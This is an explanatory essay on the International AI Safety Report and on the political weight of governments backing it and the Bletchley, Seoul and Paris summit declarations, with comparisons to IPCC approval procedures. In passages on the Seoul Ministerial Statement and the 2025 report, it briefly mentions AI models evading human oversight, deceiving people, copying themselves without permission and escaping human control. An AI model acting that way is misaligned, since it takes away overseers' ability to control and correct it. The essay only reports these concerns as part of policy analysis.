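# International AI safety reports and the political will to sign them

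## What an international AI safety report is and what signing one means

An international AI safety report surveys the scientific evidence on what advanced AI can do, what harm it could cause and how people might limit that harm. Governments commission it together and researchers write it. The best known is the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of a summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the report. Full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026.

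Governments lend their names to these reports, which people commonly call "signing" them. Some of the same governments have also signed, or refused to sign, political declarations on AI at the summits where the reports were presented. A signature reveals more about a government's intentions when the government gives up more by signing, and it gives up very little by signing a report.

The reports deal with general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are the familiar example. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also applies the term to models that predict the structure of proteins and other molecules, because researchers can adapt them to many purposes. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. Few organisations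 can afford to build one, because developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the same report.

### How the report is made

According to the UK government's web page for the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, thirty nations agreed at Bletchley to build a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI through an independent report. In a policy paper from the summit, the government announced that it had commissioned Bengio as chair and that representatives of the attending countries would advise him. The mandate covered only the gathering of evidence and left each country free to ignore the results.

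The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short list of principles and procedures, set out the working rules three months later. The chair has the final say on the report's scope, writers and content, including the wording of the published version. A secretariat helps to recruit the writers, convenes meetings, collates comments and coordinates the resulting edits. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced models, runs the secretariat jointly with Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. The 2026 edition lists nine secretariat staff from the AI Security Institute and five from Mila. Britain has agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries find it a permanent international home.

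The writing group for 2026 had more than 30 members, drawn mostly from universities and research institutes, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers. The writers summarise existing research and do no experiments of their own. Much of the important work on AI is never published in a peer-reviewed journal, so the rules allow them to cite such work if its quality is high.

Outside specialists review early drafts of the report. The writers then send a consolidated draft to the Expert Advisory Panel, to a group of senior advisers and to reviewers from companies and civil society. The senior advisers are prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed the 2026 draft. The writers consider all of this feedback and incorporate it, in the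 report's words, "where appropriate".

Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. Each participating country nominates one member, as do the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. The members listed in the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), include Canada's chief science adviser, a professor from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a Sony executive for Japan and a Department of Commerce official for the United States. Only some of these people could plausibly speak for ministers.

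The panel is supposed to meet at least twice for each report, and it sees a near-final draft. If members cannot agree, the chair decides, and any member who still objects may have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix. Ireland's member did this with the interim edition of May 2024, in a brief dissent that recorded a concern that the general tone was "excessively negative" (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*).

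Bengio and colleagues write that in 2026 the panel "provided technical feedback only". The writing team, under the chair, had full discretion over the content. In his foreword to the 2025 edition, Bengio wrote that it had been important to him that the British government agreed to the scientists' complete independence. The 2025 edition also carries a disclaimer that the report "does not represent" the views of the governments that supported the work, which was changed to "does not necessarily represent" in the 2026 edition.

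Both editions describe methods for managing risk and assess how well each works, but neither recommends a policy. The 2026 edition, for instance, reports that 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025 (documents on how a company plans to handle the risks of more capable models), but makes no recommendation on whether states should require them. It is also narrower in scope than the 2025 edition, which covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of capability, and leaves the broader concerns to other bodies such as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts under a United Nations mandate of August 2025.

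The British government slightly overstates the report's independence when it claims there was "no industry or government influence over the content". Officials sat on the panel, companies read the drafts, and staff of a British government body helped to coordinate the edits. All of them had some chance to influence the wording, but none had a veto, which is what matters for what a government's name on the report can mean. Pouget and colleagues raise a more awkward complaint, that Britain drew up the rules unilaterally. According to the later British account, the chair and the panel agreed to them.

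Each edition is written on a tight schedule to come out in time for a summit. The text of the 2025 edition was finished on 5 December 2024 and published at the end of January. In between, OpenAI released test results for a new model, o3, that were well ahead of anything the writers had seen. Bengio added a chair's note telling readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the text was written. He could add it on his own authority because no government had to clear it.

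### The climate panel does it differently

When the UK government announced the rules in February 2024, it described them as inspired by best practice at bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The rules are similar to the IPCC's on reviewing the literature but differ greatly on the role of governments.

In a fact sheet on its procedures, the IPCC (2024) distinguishes three levels of endorsement:

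- Approval applies to the Summary for Policymakers, the short text that most officials and journalists read. Government delegates discuss it line by line with the scientists until they all agree.
- Adoption applies to the synthesis report that closes each cycle of work, and goes section by section.
- Acceptance applies to the long underlying report. Governments accept it as a comprehensive, objective and balanced account, without going through the lines.

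Approving the summary can also affect the underlying report, since authors may amend the report after its acceptance where needed to make the two consistent.

In *Governmental Approval*, a chapter based partly on her own observation of IPCC plenaries, De Pryck describes how governments approve a report. They approve the outline before anyone writes the report, and comment on drafts along the way. The approval session usually lasts a week. Delegates sit in alphabetical order by country, and the authors respond to requests for changes from a podium. If a sentence meets resistance, a few delegates and authors discuss it in a "huddle" at the back of the room, or in a more formal contact group that may meet for days. If nobody can agree on the sentence, it may get a reservation, or the governments may delete it. The authors have some power, because it is hard for delegates to change a statement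 without their consent. When governments came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice from one synthesis report, the authors threatened to resign, and a compromise appeared the next day.

Governments use the procedure to protect their interests. In September 2013, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the summary's reference to cumulative emissions, the basis of the carbon budget. This was reportedly the last part of the summary to be approved, according to *Changing climate change*, a study of how the carbon budget concept passed through the IPCC. Ten years later, delegates from 195 nations spent a week on the summary of the Sixth Assessment Report and finished more than 48 hours behind schedule, according to *Contentious issues during IPCC's Synthesis Report approval* (Bose and Bomzan, 2023). The EcoWatch article *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that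 large emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, weakened the summary's message.

Government approval dilutes and delays the IPCC's text, but it also means that governments have agreed to what the text says. A delegation that agreed to a sentence in plenary cannot easily dispute it in the climate negotiations a few months later. De Pryck counts this approval among the main reasons for the IPCC's high standing with policymakers, and notes that campaigners have begun to use approved summaries as evidence in court. The AI report has no comparable approval process, so a minister can truthfully say that independent experts wrote it and that his government agreed to none of it.

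Following the IPCC's model would make AI reports much slower. Pouget and colleagues put a full IPCC cycle at five to seven years, whereas the first AI report took fifteen months from the summit to publication and still needed a note on what its writers had missed. Delegates could also easily bargain over the uncertain forecasts that make up much of any AI report. Pouget and colleagues therefore favoured two separate reports, a slow one that member states would help to write and a fast one under independent scientists. They also described an older model much closer to the AI report, the UN committee on the effects of atomic radiation. Governments give that committee data and review its drafts but do not approve them, and the General Assembly afterwards acknowledges the results. Pouget and colleagues doubted that such limited government involvement would suit AI, because radiation science is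 fairly stable and the committee avoids economic questions.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* describes an intermediate design. An advisory council could attach dissenting footnotes to an annual report, and could rewrite its language if two thirds of the council agreed. That would give governments a say in the text without giving each of them a veto.

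But ownership has limits. In 2018 the United States joined in approving the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C of warming, but put on record that its approval "should not be understood as U.S. endorsement" of all the findings. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions* suggests that the message of an approved summary may not reach even the legislators of a country that approved it. Three decades of line-by-line approval did not make leaving the IPCC very difficult for the United States, which announced its withdrawal on 7 January 2026, as the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* records.

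### The rungs of commitment

A government that wants to be seen doing something about AI risk can choose among several acts, which differ a great deal in what they cost. From the cheapest up:

1. **Nominating an expert.** The government finds someone willing to read drafts and attend meetings. It accepts no findings by doing so. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page of July 2025, a list of panel members, adds that the panel will share and promote the findings in members' own countries, which is about as close as this rung comes to a duty.

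2. **Backing a report.** The government lets its name stand among those behind the published text. It accepts no policy and takes on no legal obligation. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), a web page that it has since updated, gives a fair idea of how modest this is: Australia had a representative on the panel, independent experts wrote the report, and it makes no specific policy recommendations.

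3. **Endorsing a declaration.** Here the government adopts a political text as its own words. The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 is the model. A declaration has no legal force, but other governments, journalists and the opposition at home can quote it back at the signatory.

4. **Making a specific pledge.** The government names something it will do, so that others can notice if it does not. Support tends to thin out at this point. At Bletchley a statement on safety testing, in which governments and companies recognised the importance of working together on testing models, was already more specific than the declaration. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the European Union behind it, where thirty nations had agreed to the scientific report. China, which has a member on the report's panel, was not on the list.

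5. **Ratifying a treaty.** A treaty binds a state in international law once the state has ratified it, and a signature alone does not get it there. In the United States two thirds of the senators present must consent, so a president needs votes from both parties in almost any Senate.

This ranking is rough. A vague treaty may demand less of a state than a pledge with a budget and a deadline, and even ratification can be undone. The presidential memorandum that took the United States out of the IPCC also ordered withdrawal from the UN climate convention, which is a treaty, and Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the decision raises the question of whether a president may legally do that alone. The ranking also omits some substantial commitments, such as the staff Britain has supplied for the report's secretariat since the beginning, which is a larger contribution than signing.

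Nominating a panel member and being listed as a backer are the two least demanding ways for a country to support the report. A country can do one without the other, although the list of backers is in effect the list of countries with nominees. In July 2025 the United States still had a panel member, a deputy general counsel at the Department of Commerce, but the February 2026 edition does not list the country.

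No government literally signs the report in the way that heads of state sign a treaty. A government appears in the list of nominating countries near the front, and ministers from one or two summit hosts contribute a foreword. Still, the word has stuck, and Bengio himself used it of the American absence. Much of the coverage is looser than that:

- The law firm Wiggin's *International AI Safety Report published* calls the 2026 edition "the work of" the Expert Advisory Panel, which would make government nominees its authors.
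- Ali (2025), in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, describes the first edition as a British government report.
- A headline from IISD, a think tank on sustainable development, credits the experts with recommending solutions.
- The subtitle of *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026), a newsletter essay, announces that the United States "just walked away from global AI safety".

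The first three slips overstate what backing means, since a government that had written the text, or agreed to its solutions, would have committed itself to something. The essay also overstates it, by treating a government's choice to leave its name off a list as abandoning AI safety. That would follow only if adding its name had been a commitment, which it was not.

### What a signature says about political will

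From here on, political will means a government's readiness to accept some harm for the sake of a commitment. The harm may be economic, as when a rule slows down the country's own AI companies, or political, as when the commitment causes a quarrel with an ally or with voters. Political will is a matter of degree, and it is hard to observe when a commitment does no such harm. For example, a government that would accept strict limits on its companies and one that would accept none can both back a report that imposes no obligations.

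The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an observer thinks a given government is equally likely to have or lack the will to accept real limits on AI. If backing a report places no burden on governments, 95 out of 100 willing governments might back it, along with 90 out of 100 unwilling ones that do so for appearances. Seeing the government back the report should then raise the observer's estimate that it is willing from 50 per cent to only about 51. If a pledge is burdensome enough that 60 out of 100 willing governments make it but only 10 out of 100 unwilling ones do, seeing the government make it should raise the estimate from 50 per cent to about 86. The pledge is more informative because its burden deters more unwilling governments than willing ones, which widens the difference between the two groups.

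On the same figures, 5 in 100 willing governments decline the free report, against 10 in 100 unwilling ones, so a refusal lowers the observer's estimate that a government is willing from 50 per cent to 33. Refusals are rarer than signatures and are stronger evidence. But this calculation assumes that the observer knows how often each kind of government refuses, which is doubtful, because a government that turns down a free report must have had a reason, and that reason may have little to do with AI risk.

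The government may expect signing to create pressure to act later. De Pryck recounts that at the UN climate conference of December 2018, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed a text "welcoming" the IPCC's report on 1.5°C. Welcoming the report would have required nothing of them immediately, but they were concerned that others would later use it to call for more stringent action. A government could likewise worry that signing an account of severe AI risks would make it harder to explain why it had done nothing about them.

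A government may also object to international bodies in general. JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026) quotes the administration's complaint that many of these bodies promote "global governance" and other programmes that conflict with US sovereignty. The previous September, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the United States had told the UN Security Council that it opposed all multilateral initiatives to govern AI. Signing a report is politically damaging for an administration with those views and supporters who share them, whatever the report contains.

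A government may also refuse to sign because it thinks the text is too weak. According to Courtney Lang on a Lawfare podcast, Britain said it stayed out of a 2025 declaration in Paris because the text lacked critical guidance on global AI governance. Governments do not always give their real reasons, but Britain was paying for the report's secretariat at the time, so its refusal is hard to attribute to indifference.

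These motives matter when assessing the common claim that economic competition keeps states from signing. Competition is a natural explanation for refusing a treaty that would slow a country's companies down, but backing a report doesn't slow them down. Competition can therefore explain a refusal to back a report only indirectly, if states fear the demands that might follow.

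## 2023 to 2024: the United States, China and Europe sign together

On 1 November 2023, the opening day of the summit at Bletchley Park, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union agreed on a declaration about the risks of AI. An article in the South China Morning Post noted soon afterwards that relations between China and the West were cold at the time, and that Western governments wanted their supply chains to depend less on China. Economic rivalry did not stop these governments from signing a common text, though the text required very little of any of them.

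### Inviting China

Britain's decision to invite China was among the most disputed parts of the preparations. Britain and Japan were at odds over it by August 2023, according to *UK and Japan spar over inviting China to global AI summit* (2023), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Specialists also disagreed. *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, the think tank GovAI's summary of an expert discussion, records that several participants saw the summit as a possibly unique chance to include China. They expected other venues, such as the G7 and the OECD, to exclude it, and thought Beijing would be more inclined to reject principles that Western states had begun to write without it. One participant thought Britain should not invite China.

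James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, confirmed China's invitation in September. He argued that Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI while excluding one of the technology's leading nations, HuffPost UK reported. The loudest objections came from his own party. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, said engaging with China "only makes us look weak". He later said the government's stance "smells of appeasement", The Independent reported. A week before the summit, Liz Truss, a former prime minister, asked her successor, Rishi Sunak, to withdraw the invitation. HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit* quotes her argument that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed". She wanted Britain to work with its allies instead, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's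 AI agenda* (2023).

Truss's objection would have been serious against a treaty, but it matters less for a declaration that contains almost nothing its signatories could breach. Duncan Smith worried about how the invitation would look, and the government did end up in a public quarrel with its own side over it. Britain showed more political will by inviting China than any country did by signing. A year later, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, called the invitation "politically challenging but ultimately correct".

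Britain limited China's part in the summit. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, spoke there and called for collaboration against the unintended harms of frontier models. Chinese officials attended on both days, but Britain did not invite them to a public meeting on safety and security risks, according to the South China Morning Post. The University of Southampton's *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) reports that Wu joined the government leaders' closed meetings on the second day, though nobody publicly acknowledged this at the time.

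Beijing's motives are uncertain. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security told *Time* that Chinese officials might be concerned about advanced AI, but that joining the discussion could also serve them in other ways, at the very least by giving China time to develop its own AI (Henshall and Gordon, 2023). Either motive could explain why China signed, since signing placed no obligations on it.

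### What the declaration contains and what it leaves out

The UK government published the text as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In it, the governments wrote that the most significant capabilities of frontier AI models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were concerned that people might misuse a model on purpose, or might fail to control it because it does not do what they intended. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also accepted that dangerous capabilities are hard to predict, partly because nobody fully understands them.

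Most of the remaining text covers the interests of different signatories. For developing countries, it includes a passage on capacity building and the digital divide, and for governments with an AI industry, a reminder to consider "a pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. It also mentions human rights, privacy, bias, clean energy and biodiversity.

The declaration sets no limit on what anyone may build and no level of danger at which a developer must stop. It creates no inspector or penalty, commits no funding, and does not mention military AI. The only plan with a date is to meet again in 2024.

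Stronger ideas were in circulation. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists several that participants discussed over the two days:

- Governments would in due course turn companies' voluntary commitments into law or regulation.
- Developers might have to prove some models safe before deploying them, with a presumption that the models are otherwise dangerous.
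- Governments would test models early in training as well as before and after release.
- AI in critical infrastructure would have an infallible off-switch.

The declaration contains what all the participants could accept that week. They agreed to use the next summits, in South Korea and France, to revisit the proposals that might have constrained a company.

The scientific report was easier to agree on. A shared, evidence-based understanding of the risks was already the first item on the declaration's agenda, and on 2 November the countries present agreed to support what was then called the "State of the Science" report. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) lists the same countries as the declaration, plus Mexico. New Zealand, which was on neither list, had an expert on the report's panel months before it joined the declaration in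 October 2024.

### The interim report of May 2024

Bengio's team had about six months to produce the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), which came out on 17 May, four days before the summit in Seoul. It has about ninety pages before the references and cites more than 850 works. The 75 contributors included panel members nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. China nominated Yi Zeng, and the United States nominated Saif Khan. Bengio kept companies out of this edition to avoid conflicts of interest, but invited them to submit evidence for the next.

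The writers described a technology that was growing quickly in measurable ways. Developers of the leading models were using about four times more computing power for training each year and 2.5 times more data, while algorithms became 1.5 to 3 times more efficient. If that continued, some models would be trained by the end of 2026 with 40 to 100 times the computing power of the largest published in 2023. (Three years of fourfold growth multiply to 64.)

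The report found the best evidence for harms that were already happening, such as scams, fake sexual images and biased decisions. The evidence for catastrophic harm was thin at that point. The report found no substantial evidence that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated cyber tasks, and no strong evidence that it made pathogens easier to obtain than the internet already did. There was broad agreement that the models of the day were not capable enough to escape human control. But the report also found that developers understood little about how their own models worked, and that no known technique gave strong assurance against harm.

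The report openly records the experts' disagreements about the future. Some thought progress would most likely slow down, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. Much of this disagreement was about whether more data and computing power would be enough to fix problems such as unreliability, or whether that would take new research breakthroughs. The experts were also divided on how plausible a loss of control was, when it might happen and how hard it would be to prevent. The writers attributed many of these disagreements to differing expectations about what society would do to limit the risks and how well that would work.

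Ireland's nominee, whose complaint about the negative tone appears in the report, also considered the lack of human rights assessments a significant omission. The report contains no dissent from any other panel member, including the Chinese and American nominees, though this bound neither government. The writers came closest to giving advice in the conclusion, where they argued that the precautionary principle implies an urgent need to build consensus and put resources into dealing with the risks, but they did not say who should provide those resources.

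### The texts agreed in Seoul

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, partly online. Leaders issued a declaration with an annexed statement on safety science, ministers issued a longer statement, and companies made pledges. The table compares the government texts with those from Bletchley.

| Text | Date | Governments named | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes |
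| Agreement to support the scientific report | 2 November 2023 | 29 countries and the EU | Yes |
| Statement on safety testing | 2 November 2023 | 10 countries and the EU | No |
| Seoul Declaration and annexed Statement of Intent | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | No |

Leaders from Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union agreed to the Seoul Declaration. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces it along with the other government texts. The declaration treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals, and backed the AI safety institutes that several countries had founded or planned, including Britain's, now the AI Security Institute.

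In the annexed Statement of Intent, the same leaders shared an ambition to link these bodies in an international network. They also said they meant to let scientific assessments, including the *International AI Safety Report*, "guide and align" their policies where appropriate. This went well beyond nominal support and was the strongest backing the United States gave the report in these texts.

The Ministerial Statement had more signatories: Australia, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Israel, Italy, Japan, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. It is also more specific about danger than the other government texts. Ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks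 if it meaningfully helped someone to acquire chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

According to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, the hosts invited China only to the ministers' meeting, so its absence from the leaders' texts is not evidence that it was unwilling to sign. The Ministerial Statement is a better test. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024) lists China among the governments attending on the day of the ministers' meeting, and both The Independent and MLex's *Nations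 commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that China took part but did not join the agreement.

It is unclear why China stayed out. The statement's language on human rights is an unlikely reason, since China had accepted similar words at Bletchley. One difference is that the ministers recognised a growing role for themselves in promoting "credible external evaluations" of frontier models developed in their own countries. China may have disliked that if it did not want outsiders examining its companies' models, but this is a guess.

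In Seoul, one Chinese company, Zhipu.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May. The other fifteen original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and xAI. Nvidia, Magic and two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined in February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported.

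The AGORA archive of AI policy documents has the full wording in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the French summit. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If it could not, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". No government signed anything so strict in either year. But the commitments are voluntary, and each company chooses its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and may change its approach if it explains why. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty companies had published a policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

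In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Bengio welcomed the pledges but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

### Why agreement came easily

The verbs in these texts help explain why governments signed them. In the Bletchley Declaration governments "affirm", "welcome", "recognise", "note" and "encourage", none of which requires them to do anything. The strongest verb is "resolve", and they resolve to work together, sustain a dialogue and support a network of research. Only one passage extends to action, with governments resolving to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times in about two pages, and the text twice allows for "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", so any signatory could decide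 that its circumstances required no action.

The Seoul texts are longer but no firmer. In the Statement of Intent, the leaders "express our shared intent to take steps toward fostering" a common scientific understanding and list steps they "may" take. The ministers' plan for risk thresholds came "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration", so a government could keep its word without ever adopting a threshold. The ministers only "note" the interim report's publication, which is weaker than "welcoming" it, the verb that four governments had resisted for the IPCC's report in 2018.

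None of this would have reduced a signatory's market share. American and Chinese companies could still train the same models and sell them to the same customers after Bletchley. Nobody enforced the texts either, so governments did not have to worry that a rival would sign and then cheat, which is usually the hardest problem in an agreement between competitors. Because nobody offered states real limits in these two years, the record can't settle whether competition keeps them from accepting such limits.

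So many governments could sign the same text only because its wording was vague. Still, the Ministerial Statement is more detailed than the leaders' declaration and has far more signatories, so the table does not quite show a steady loss of support as the texts became more specific. Differences in who was invited explain part of the pattern. In one case, China was present but did not join a more specific text.

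### The case for a real first step

Some observers thought that criticism of this kind missed the point of a first meeting. The president of the Carnegie Endowment conceded in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (Cuéllar, 2023) that Britain had not come close to solving every policy problem, but he still called the summit a major diplomatic breakthrough. The Seoul texts give this view some support. Governments at Bletchley had written loosely of "issues of control", and six months later 27 countries described particular capabilities that would worry them. Officials now had the beginnings of the shared description they would need to negotiate limits on AI, although China had agreed only to the looser Bletchley wording.

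The AI safety institutes are better evidence of political will than the declaration. Britain and the United States announced theirs around the time of the Bletchley summit, and Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced their own by the end of the Seoul summit. CSIS considered the new institutes and the agreement to link them the substantive results of Seoul, and expected governments' capacity for work on AI safety to rise dramatically. A government that founds an institute has to provide staff and a budget, which signing the declaration did not require. Canada's institute received 50 million Canadian dollars over five years.

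The institutes had government-funded staff who could examine frontier models, but they needed the companies' permission to do it. Four leading developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give Britain's institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI* also quotes evaluators who thought that the tests suited companies better than regulators or the public.

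## Early 2025: the first full report and the refusals in Paris

On 29 January 2025, the countries that had met at Bletchley received the full scientific report they had agreed to support. Ninety-six experts contributed to it, including nominees of the United States, Britain and China. The third AI summit opened in Paris twelve days later. China signed the leaders' declaration there, but the United States and Britain refused.

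### What the first full report found

Bengio's team sorted the risks of general-purpose AI into three classes:

- **Malicious use.** People use a model to do harm on purpose, for example to defraud someone with a cloned voice, manipulate public opinion, break into computers, or plan a biological or chemical attack.
- **Malfunctions.** A model does harm that nobody intended. It may give false medical advice or treat some groups of people worse than others. This class also includes loss of control, a hypothetical future in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it.
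- **Systemic risks.** These come from the spread of the technology through society more than from what any single model can do. They include job losses, dependence on a few companies and countries, environmental damage, and harm to privacy and copyright.

The evidence on malicious use had changed in the eight months since the interim report, which had found no strong evidence that AI helped people obtain pathogens. In newer experiments, a model sometimes planned the production of biological weapons better than human experts with internet access did. In response, one company raised its assessment of its best model's biological risk from "low" to "medium". Researchers had also built systems that could find and exploit some software vulnerabilities on their own. The International AI Safety Report cautioned that making a real weapon would still take a lot of further expertise and resources, and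 that much of the relevant research is classified.

The International AI Safety Report contained less news about loss of control. It described modest progress towards the abilities this scenario would probably require, such as using computers autonomously and evading human oversight. There was still broad consensus that the models of the day could not pose this risk.

### The evidence dilemma

A government that reads these findings has to decide whether to act before the evidence is complete. The International AI Safety Report called this the "evidence dilemma". AI can improve in sudden leaps, so a risk may become serious before researchers can study it. The report gave the example of students cheating with AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. Measures based on thin evidence might prove unnecessary or ineffective. But if a government waits for strong evidence, the harm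 may arrive while society is unprepared, and in some cases it may be too late to limit it. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues added that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work.

Disagreement among scientists matters here because it can change what they should advise a government to do. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a rule would cost a country 1 billion dollars and prevent a disaster costing 20 billion. The rule is worth having if the chance of the disaster is above 5 per cent. An expert who puts the chance at 1 per cent should advise the government to wait, and one who puts it at 20 per cent should advise it to act. If the rule has an even chance of working, the chance of disaster has to be above 10 per cent to justify it.

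The International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, recorded wide disagreement among its contributors. Some thought that risks such as AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control were decades away, while others thought that AI could harm a whole society within a few years. Some considered loss of control in the next several years implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. The contributors still disagreed about how fast AI would improve, and companies had just found a new way to improve it by letting a trained model use more computing power on each problem.

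A government that would rather wait has respectable grounds to do so, because it can cite the experts who think the danger is remote and still describe the report accurately.

However, the argument for waiting depends on how much acting would cost. If the rule in the example cost 100 million dollars instead of 1 billion and was certain to work, it would be worth adopting if the chance of disaster were above 0.5 per cent, and even the more relaxed expert would support it. Disagreement about the probability of a catastrophe is a much better reason to postpone an expensive restriction on companies than to postpone a cheap requirement that they share information.

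The experts also agreed on a good deal that bears on policy. As in the interim report, they found that some harms were already well established and that developers understood little about how their own models worked. They also agreed on these points:

- No combination of techniques can yet fully resolve the established harms, and nobody can guarantee that a given system will never do a given thing.
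- Existing tests often miss hazards. Outside evaluators often need more time and more access to the models than companies give them.
- Companies know far more about their systems than governments do.

Whether a government expects a catastrophe in three years or thirty, it has reason to want better tests and more information from companies. The report also records a broad consensus on which questions need answers, such as what level of risk should trigger countermeasures and how policymakers can get the information they need to protect the public.

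Companies and governments were already developing two partial ways out of the dilemma. They could decide in advance which evidence of danger would trigger which measures, as companies had promised to do in Seoul, or they could require developers to show evidence of safety before releasing a model. Deciding on triggers in advance is especially useful when experts disagree, because governments can agree on what they would do if the evidence of danger appeared without settling who is right. The ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals for such thresholds ready for Paris.

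### What the Paris declaration contains

Ministers Clara Chappaz of France and Peter Kyle of Britain wrote a joint foreword to the January report. They expected it to lay "the foundation for important discussions" in Paris and declared that there would be "no adoption of this technology without safety". But the leaders' declaration does not mention the report, the risk thresholds, catastrophic harm, biological weapons or loss of control.

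France chaired the summit together with India. The declaration's official title is the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), and it has six priorities:

1. Making AI more accessible, to reduce digital divides.
2. Ensuring that AI is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy.
3. Helping innovation to thrive while avoiding market concentration.
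4. Encouraging uses of AI that are good for jobs and growth.
5. Making AI sustainable for people and the planet.
6. Strengthening international cooperation on governance.

The declaration is in some respects more concrete than Bletchley's. Nine countries founded a platform and incubator for public-interest AI projects, and the signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency. They also wanted a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work.

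In the statement's one short paragraph on safety, the signatories "commend" the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note" the voluntary commitments that companies made there. The only risks they promise to keep addressing are those to "information integrity", that is, roughly, the spread of false or misleading information. Elsewhere they reaffirm their commitment to set up a scientific panel on AI at the United Nations. They backed this panel before it existed but did not back the scientific body that had reported two weeks earlier.

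The choice of host helps explain this. In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, Kraus (2025) describes how France proposed that the European Union's AI Act cover general-purpose models. Eighteen months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules and arguing for voluntary self-regulation. By then France had a promising developer of its own, Mistral. French priorities had therefore shifted well before Donald Trump won the November 2024 US election, so the summit's emphasis on opportunity was not simply a concession to Washington.

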